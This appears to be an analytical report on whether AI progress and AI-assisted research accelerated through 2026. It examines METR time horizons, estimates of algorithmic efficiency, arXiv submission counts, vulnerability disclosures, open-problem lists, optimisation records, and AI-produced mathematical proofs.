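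Comparing the pace before and after the flat stretch avoids this problem. METR puts GPT-2's horizon between 0.5 and 3 seconds, and GPT-3.5 reached about 30 seconds three years later, so the horizon doubled every 6 to 11 months. After the flat stretch, it rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every three months. Even with METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, about seven hours, the doubling time would be about four months. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but this comparison can only place its start somewhere between 2022 and early 2025.

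### The S-curve reading

An S-curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to the horizons of 15 record models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean progress was already slowing.

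The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale. Squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10%, or 17 minutes, counts as a bigger error than predicting zero for GPT-4. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

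Their second model explains why progress might look exponential and then level off. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. When the first flattens, the second keeps the product rising, so exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying language models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattens.

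Later models allow a direct test. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. The first curve's inflection is in June 2025, when the leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes, so it implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. The revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about five hours. The exponential projections below start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and run for one year.

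| Projection | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | At most 3 to 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 93 hours |

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The seven-month trend predicts about half that, and the faster trend since 2023 comes closest. The figure is also about ten times the first S-curve's ceiling. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released the day after Ge and colleagues posted their paper, exceeded that ceiling, with a 95% interval that started above five hours.

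The two-part model does better but still falls short. The seven-month trend stood at about five hours in July 2026, and reasoning could at most double the total from its inflection onwards, so the model allows roughly 10 to 15 hours. These results rule out the plateaus that Ge and colleagues estimated. A higher plateau remains possible, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its final height. METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves at all.

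### Models that outgrow the longest tasks

None of the tasks in METR's January collection takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The data can show where a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the model fails on a good number of tasks. When it succeeds on most of the long ones, the estimate depends on the slope of the fitted curve, which very short tasks strongly influence.

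METR demonstrated the problem by counting Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The better results lowered the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for failures on easy tasks. Most other reasonable changes to the method also reduce the estimate.

| Change in method | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon |
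|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Down by up to about 35% |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Down 40%, to 7.2 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10% to 15% |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Down about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The effect of keeping only private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The last correction is needed because the tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated. About 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so the errors can be large.

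Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks have only a moderate effect on a trend over several years. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 92 days. If the long tasks were half as long as METR estimates, the doubling time would be 107 days. Such errors have a much larger effect on estimates of a recent change of pace. The measured horizon a little more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the same error could account for nearly all of that gain if it affected only the tasks that separate the two models. METR (2026) cites a warning from Cunningham that misjudged task lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025 for this reason.

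*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of tasks Opus 4.6 can complete. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Relative to the pace of progress, the noise is nearly twice as large as in the invented index used earlier to show how long a doubled pace takes to detect. An analyst who doesn't know when the pace doubled would therefore need roughly a year of data instead of eight months. All models are tested on the same tasks, and any errors they share as a result would shorten the wait somewhat.

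In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, the best-known measure of AI progress could not track the strongest models, at a time when progress at Anthropic may have been accelerating. Forecasters instead estimated horizons from ECI scores, as in the figures that Naam disputes, but these estimates assume that the old relationship between the two measures still holds.

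### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR released a new collection of tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months (110 days). That is between the January figures of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023, so the time horizon shows no sign of a second acceleration.

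The January revision moved the estimated doubling time by 20 days without any change in the models, so the change from 89 to 110 days does not establish a slowdown. Comparing Opus 4.6's 12 hours with GPT-6 Astra's working week is a reliable way to measure the pace within 2026 only if both models have attempted the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

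Faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon wouldn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research, because it could happen even if the underlying models improved at a steady pace. An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. METR points out that horizons should therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point before AI reaches that level.

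The trend also covers a narrow kind of work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Models did much worse on the tasks in the November update that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes similar judgment, and a doubling time based on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at it.

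## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency over time

Capability measures such as the ECI and the time horizon rise both when methods improve and when training runs get larger. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are meant to exclude the effect of larger runs, so they test more directly whether research has sped up. But efficiency is much harder to measure than capability, and Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of its growth differ by an order of magnitude.

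Comparing old and new methods is difficult mainly because nobody has trained most of the models the comparison would need. No developer in 2012 spent enough to match a 2023 language model, so researchers have to infer what that would have cost.

### Rerunning old and new methods

The most direct approach is an experiment. Researchers choose a score s, train models with an old method and a new one until both reach it, and compare the compute C that each method used:

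yearly gain = [C_old(s) / C_new(s)]^(1/T)

Here T is the number of years between the two methods. Hernandez and Brown made this comparison in 2020 with 15 openly available image-recognition models. They found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 network, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore rose about 1.7 times a year, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated contribution of better algorithms depends on the target score. An older method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. It might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes nearly all progress look algorithmic.

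Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment on small language models. They trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Better text alone reduced it by a factor of 12 over the same period, and better recipes alone by a factor of 3.7.

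Multiplying those two gains would give a 44-fold improvement, three times what Patel and Han measured for the combination. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, reports a similar gap. The individual gains from the changes it tested multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the gains reported in research papers will therefore probably overestimate progress in efficiency.

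### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Researchers can also use models that already exist. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), added the date:

L = A / [N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))]^α + B / [D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))]^β

L is the error in predicting text, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data and Y the publication date. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods reduce the number of parameters and the amount of data, respectively, needed to reach a given error. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

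Fitting many versions of this equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 gave a halving time of roughly 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. This means efficiency multiplied by about 3 each year, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false. Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter acknowledges that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

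Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed developers to differ. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted

ln[score / (1 − score)] = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ C + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε

The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. δ is the improvement that all developers share in a period, ν is a developer's own advantage, and ε is the residual for a single model. A shared improvement of δ raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β₁). With β₁ = 0.789 and δ = 0.692 for the last period, the shared improvement from early 2023 to late 2024 is equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, or growth of about 3.5 times a year.

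### Comparing models of equal capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues started from the capability scores behind the ECI, on their original scale, and assumed that within one family of models

capability = k ln C + b

The coefficient k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If a later model has the same capability as an earlier one but a b that is higher by Δb, then its k ln C is lower by Δb, so the later model needed exp(Δb / k) times less compute.

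To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6 times a year

The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. The estimate for the whole field therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company.

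A simpler version needs no k. The analyst picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits

log₁₀ C = constant − g × t

The yearly gain is 10^g. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this method as a check and got gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They considered the method unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses it as the main method, with models from 2023 to 2025 and an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median across capability levels was 16 times a year. A weighted average of the logarithmic slopes gave 57 times, rounded to 60 in the title.

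The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest line covers less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of training compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with about an order of magnitude less, a gap too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Dropping Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the average to 44 times a year but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

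Scher's estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on the leading model's outputs. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, which shifts some compute from training to use. Catch-up progress could therefore accelerate because there are better models to copy, even if frontier research does not speed up.

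| Estimate | Period | Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Rerunning image models | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Rerunning small language models | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Scaling law with period effects | 3.5 | none given |
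| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Equal capability, using k | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Equal capability, cheapest models | 16 (median) | 2–30,000 |

The rise in these estimates, from 1.7 times a year in the 2010s to 16 in 2023–2025, may not reflect an acceleration, because the methods also changed. Patel and Han's estimate, which also runs to 2025, is the lowest of all. The later estimates also include some gains from post-training (the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text), which the older ones left out.

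Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year: the 8-month halving time above, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a rate based on the falling price of using open models. The last reflects the cost of running models, not training them, and there is no strong reason for the two costs to fall at the same rate.

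### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Training compute and algorithms have improved together for years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, while efficiency has improved roughly 2 to 6 times a year. If both grow steadily, a capability trend reveals only their combined effect:

capability gained per year = k × ln(yearly growth of compute) + Δb

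Ho, Denain and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 units a year. The table shows possible splits of that gain between compute and algorithmic progress, assuming compute grows fivefold each year. Every row fits the trend equally well.

| Value of k | Gained from compute | Gained from algorithms | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3 times |
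| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.1 times |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.8 times |

More models of the same kind would not help separate the effects of compute and methods, because later models would still have both more compute and better methods. Researchers need cases in which the two vary separately, such as large models with old methods or small models with new ones. Large models with old methods are rare because nobody wants to spend heavily on an outdated design. Researchers usually use families like Llama instead, but the three Llama generations already give different values of k.

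Estimating k from all models at once makes the problem worse. The models that use the most compute are also the newest, so the fitted effect of compute includes some of the benefit of better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues got a k of 0.22 this way and an efficiency gain of only 2.7- to 3.5-fold per year. The narrower intervals around those figures don't account for this bias.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

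So far, the calculations have ignored the finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by training small versions of both at increasing sizes. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove fell as a power of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C. In the revised version of the paper, the advantage rises from 7.9 times to 29 times between two levels of error within the experiments.

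Most other improvements showed no such dependence on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the transformer's later refinements, the exponent hardly changed. The one other scale-dependent gain they identified came from a better balance between model size and training data.

Extrapolating these changes to the training runs of 2023 gives a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency since 2012, or 2.1-fold per year. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 calculations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold per year. The smaller gain at small scale is probably part of the reason Patel and Han's estimate is so low, since their largest runs used 10^19 calculations, about a thousandth as many as the 2023 runs.

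The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the total is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. It would be about 500 times if the gap were 25% smaller and about 36,000 times if it were 25% larger. The extrapolation also conflicts with the statistical estimate. At around 10^22 calculations, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credit the transformer with a gain of 8.4 times, while Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer at 352 times. The experiments are strong evidence that scale matters, but they don't establish how large the effect is at the frontier.

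If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same design, mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because each model is larger than the last, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate by that measure is zero.

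The 63% figure can also be used to estimate the effect of faster chip purchases on measured efficiency. It is based on training compute growing about 4.1 times a year. If a spending boom doubled that pace on a logarithmic scale, to about 17 times a year, measured efficiency would grow 1.63² = 2.7 times a year instead of 1.63. The slope would double without any new discoveries. Similarly, a slowdown in chip purchases could hide a real acceleration in research.

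### Could these series show a break?

If the pace of efficiency progress doubled on a logarithmic scale, a gain of 3 times a year would become 9 times a year. Both figures are well within the range of 1.5 to 64 around the best-known estimate, and within the range of 1 to 50 around the Rosetta Stone estimate, so comparing estimates from two periods could easily miss a doubling.

Acceleration can be detectable even when efficiency estimates have wide ranges, because an error that affects both periods equally can partly cancel. In 2024, for example, capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Efficiency's share of that growth depends on k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute. If compute kept growing 5 times a year and k is 0.168, the efficiency gain rose from 1.6 to 12 times a year. With a k of 0.12 it rose from 3.8 to 62 times, and with a k of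 0.20 from 1.2 to 6.3 times. Efficiency progress speeds up in all three cases, but the size of the speedup ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of 12 on a logarithmic scale.

This calculation adds no independent evidence of a break, since it uses the same capability scores. It also counts reasoning models as a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that, on some science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more training compute. If efficiency triples each year, that equals about two years of progress, so it could be a one-time jump in level rather than an acceleration.

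Researchers have occasionally tested directly for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested five cutoffs, the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, by letting the rate differ before and after each one. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. One large difference among five tests is weak evidence of acceleration, and they describe the test as underpowered. The transformer was introduced in 2017, so even a real change in the rate that year could reflect one method whose benefits grew with scale.

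Of the 2026 estimates, the regression by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to estimating a rate that varies over time, because it has a separate effect for each of three periods. Compute was 7.8 times as effective in the second period as in the first, which ended in September 2023, and 7.5 times as effective in the third as in the first. The third period ended in March 2025. Taken literally, these estimates imply that shared progress stopped in 2024, while the capability of leading models was accelerating.

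The evidence for the apparent stop is weak. If the errors in the two period effects are treated as independent and β₁ as known, the gain between the last two periods could be anything from 0.3 to 3.5 times. Normal progress of 3 times a year would have produced a gain of about 2.3 times, well within that interval. The estimates also change with the sample. For ten major developers, the gains are 1.5 and then 2.2 times, which suggests continued progress. For the larger half of those developers' models, the gains are 40 and 51 times, because the estimated benefit of compute is much smaller in that group. Excluding reasoning models also removes the most important new method of the period.

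When Scher's data are restricted to models released from July 2024 onwards, the median is about 17 times a year, almost the same as for the whole period. This gives no sign that catch-up progress was speeding up, although many of the lines are based on so few models that a moderate change could go unnoticed.

Differences between individual models are the main obstacle to detecting acceleration. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, after controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If these differences are normally distributed on a log scale, their standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. That equals 16 months of progress if efficiency triples each year, whereas the noise in the hypothetical index used earlier was about two months.

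With that much noise, the slope formula implies that an analyst who knows the date of the break needs about 40 independent models a year, for two years before it and two years after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled pace. With only one year on each side, the analyst needs about 330 a year. Many models in real datasets are variants of one another, so a dataset that looks large enough may contain too few independent models. Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from a leaderboard on which 770 models came from 211 base models. They had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for large proprietary models.

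Repeating Patel and Han's experiment every year, at the same few levels of compute, would avoid much of this noise and prevent the effects of larger training runs from being mistaken for better methods. Even so, year-to-year changes would be hard to interpret. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave much worse results than the 2019 text, probably because the benchmarks don't test most of what it contains. Small experiments would also miss methods that help only at scale, and outsiders can rerun only the methods that developers publish. A public series showing steady progress would therefore be only weak evidence that AI isn't already speeding up research inside a leading company.

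## Public counts of papers, discoveries and speed records

Researchers can count papers, proofs, security flaws and speed records directly, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency. Some of these counts are monthly and go back decades, so trend tests work far better on them than on a dozen record-setting models. But a count can speed up or stay flat for reasons unrelated to how fast knowledge is growing.

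### Papers

arXiv is the server where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second about two.

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent search the monthly counts for changes in growth (Contaldi 2026). The agent fitted joined straight lines to the logarithm of the count, corrected for the season and the number of weekdays, and used the BIC to decide how many bends to keep. It found two bends after the pandemic. The first, in mid-2022, came before ChatGPT and was due entirely to computer science, while other fields kept growing at about 8% a year. The second came between December 2025 and February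 2026, soon after developers released several models that could work for long periods without supervision. Adding the second bend lowered the BIC by 41, or by 25 after a correction for correlated errors. By comparison, adding the 2024 bend to a fit of the ECI lowered that fit's BIC by only 3.4.

The second bend is therefore well established, but it is missing from the main AI categories.

| Field | Growth in papers, January–September 2025 | Growth in papers, January–September 2026 |
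|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 41% | 43% |
| Language processing | 21% | 19% |
| Machine learning | 20% | 25% |
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 4% | 22% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 14% | 11% |

The number of AI papers grew quickly in both years, but hardly any faster in 2026 than before. Estimates of this growth depend on how papers are counted. Avasthi (2026) repeats arXiv's figure that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, whereas Contaldi's yearly rates compound to a twofold increase. Contaldi counts a paper in every category its authors chose. The larger figure may include only papers with artificial intelligence as their main category, in which case some of the growth would come from changes in how authors label their papers.

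Mathematics changed most, although a survey found that mathematicians used AI agents less than researchers in any other field it covered. Contaldi argues that the change is larger in fields where more of the work is formal reasoning and writing rather than experiment. Mathematicians posted 8,203 papers in September 2026, up from 3,945 a year earlier. About two thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors, and single-author papers rose by 70%.

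### Why papers can multiply faster than results

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined the full text of about 70,000 papers and found that the number of figures, tables and theorems per paper had stayed flat. Established authors put their names on more papers each year, but the increase disappears when credit for each paper is divided among its coauthors.

Brand also tested whether researchers were using AI to check their proofs. If they were, newer proofs should contain fewer of the errors AI can catch. AI agents reviewed 4,800 proofs and found that the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025. Most of these comparisons stop before the upturn in paper counts in early 2026, so they can't show what the extra papers contain. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) has the same limitation. It examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025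 and found only limited effects.

AI makes papers easier to write, so people will publish results that were previously not worth the effort. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, ten of them important, and AI-assisted writing adds another 100 with one important result among them. The count doubles while important results rise by 10%. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of this. Complex writing used to correlate with better papers, but in papers written with AI it correlates with worse ones. The study also found that scientists who adopt AI for drafting produce 24% to 89% more papers. Contaldi treats this result with caution. The study dates adoption by an author's first abstract that looks AI-written, which is more likely to appear in a month when the author has many papers. The method also finds a boost when it is given placebo adoption dates.

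*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) sensibly distinguishes workload and visibility, which submission counts measure, from the value of new knowledge. Judging that value requires checking whether the work is correct and novel and seeing whether others build on it, which takes years.

The count can also miss real advances. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts to its own online repository, so arXiv's monthly total did not include them. That same month, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable. arXiv still received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

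### Software vulnerabilities

A count of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, is closer to a count of discoveries, because someone has to confirm each one before it enters a public database. The table compares 2025 with the part of 2026 for which counts were available in August. The last column scales the 2026 figure to a full year.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate relative to 2025 |
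|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Across all software, the US National Vulnerability Database had as many entries by early August as in the whole of 2025.

These changes are too large to be luck. If cURL's flaws had been reported independently at a constant rate, about 15 of the 45 would have been reported in 2026, but 36 were. Reports aren't fully independent, since one automated scan can find many flaws at once, but clustering on that scale is unlikely in four separate projects. It is harder to establish how many of the flaws AI found. AI found at least 18 of the OpenSSL flaws, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 entries mention AI, and finders don't have to disclose their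 tools.

Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to the security company VulnCheck, while all recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Many of the new finds may be minor, since the more severe categories grew more slowly in most databases. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the gap could narrow later.

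Another weakness is that the disclosure dates don't show when flaws were found. Companies usually disclose a flaw when they fix it, and Microsoft releases its fixes in monthly batches. Faster fixing would therefore raise the count even if discovery had not sped up. Many flaws also sit in old code for years, and a capable AI can find a large number of them in a first pass. If this backlog explains most of the rise, the rate of discovery will fall once it is gone.

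### Lists of open problems

A fixed list of unsolved problems avoids the inflation that affects paper counts, because its compiler chose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved. But such lists yield very few solutions. By August 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems set in 2000. The latest dated solution on David Hilbert's 1900 list was from 1998. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, of which 13 came by 2010 and none were credited to AI.

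Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mainly in number theory and combinatorics, is a little more informative. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, three more were at least partly solved, two of them by AI. At the old rate, there would be about an 11% chance of three or more solutions in that time, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

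Paul Erdős left a large number of mathematical problems, and solutions to them seem to have accelerated in 2024 and again in 2026, when many were credited to AI. However, Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for these problems, warns that its updates show when a problem's status changed, which may be decades after someone solved it. Dating each solution by the publication year of the cited paper helps, but it doesn't explain the rise in 2024.

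### Speed records and optimisation

Optimisation gives cleaner measurements because each series tracks one number under fixed rules. None of the seven series below had clearly changed slope by August 2026.

| Series | What it measures | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a fixed error on fixed hardware | Regular gains since September 2025, five contributions by AI |
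| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | AI cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program against a frozen version | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, used in planning and scheduling | Gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% in 2022–2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of mixed-integer programs | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
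| Hutter Prize | Smallest compressed size of a fixed Wikipedia extract | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | How fast the number of steps must grow with the size of the matrices | From 2.3737 in 2010 to 2.3713 in 2024 |

Several of these flat trends provide little evidence about 2026. Gurobi publishes one figure a year and its latest was for 2025, so the series could not yet show any effect of the newest AI. The Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent had too few recent records to reveal a moderate change. The nanoGPT contest is the closest to AI research, but its baseline is uncertain. Contestants spent 2024 mostly catching up with known methods, then made little progress until September 2025. The regular gains since then could be an acceleration, helped by AI that nobody credited, or a return to the normal pace.

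The chess program Stockfish gives the best evidence of no change in pace. Each new version plays 20,000 games under identical conditions, which leaves an error of only a few rating points. At the usual pace, the program would gain about 30 points between January and August, so a doubled pace should have been visible. Contributors credited a language model in only one change during that time, and that change made the program 0.6% faster. However, chess programming is a narrow field, and the easy gains may be gone.

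The lack of acceleration is surprising, because AI does well on problems of this type. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported advances on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power.

### Why fields might differ

Spending is one possible explanation. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million worth of Claude Mythos Preview usage to find and fix vulnerabilities, far more than a chess program is likely to attract. If spending is the cause, progress in a flat field should speed up when someone spends heavily on it, even with the same models.

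AI may also be better at some kinds of work than others, relative to people. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but was not close to replacing the company's research scientists. If that unevenness is why some fields have not sped up, extra spending would help them little, and they would speed up only when better models arrived.

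Secrecy matters most for AI research itself. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it private. Anthropic also deliberately limits how much its Fable 5 model helps outsiders build frontier language models. If secrecy is hiding progress, public series should stay flat while companies make rapid gains internally, and occasionally jump suddenly when a company publishes.

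Finally, poor records can hide a change in a trend, because wrong dates and missing events blur the point where it bends. If so, the best-measured fields should show the sharpest acceleration, but Stockfish is a clear counterexample.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Within weeks, AI produced results that changed several of the series. In September OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, described in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to do even slightly better than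 standard approximations.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day.

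| Series | Before autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems | One of seven solved | Navier–Stokes in September, Riemann in November |
| Smale's 18 problems, set in 1998 | Five solved, one with AI | The same two problems |
| Hilbert's problems | Last dated solution in 1998 | Riemann |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 2.3713 | 2.25 in October |
| Steps to compute a Fourier transform of n numbers | n log n since the 1960s | Slightly fewer in October, about n√(log n) in November |

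The matrix exponent shows that a flat trend can be a poor guide to the near future. It fell by 0.12 in October, about fifty times its total fall in the fourteen years to 2024. On 24 November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible value, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, so the exponent will stay flat however fast mathematics advances. OpenAI also proved that its November result for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, is essentially the best possible in the standard model.

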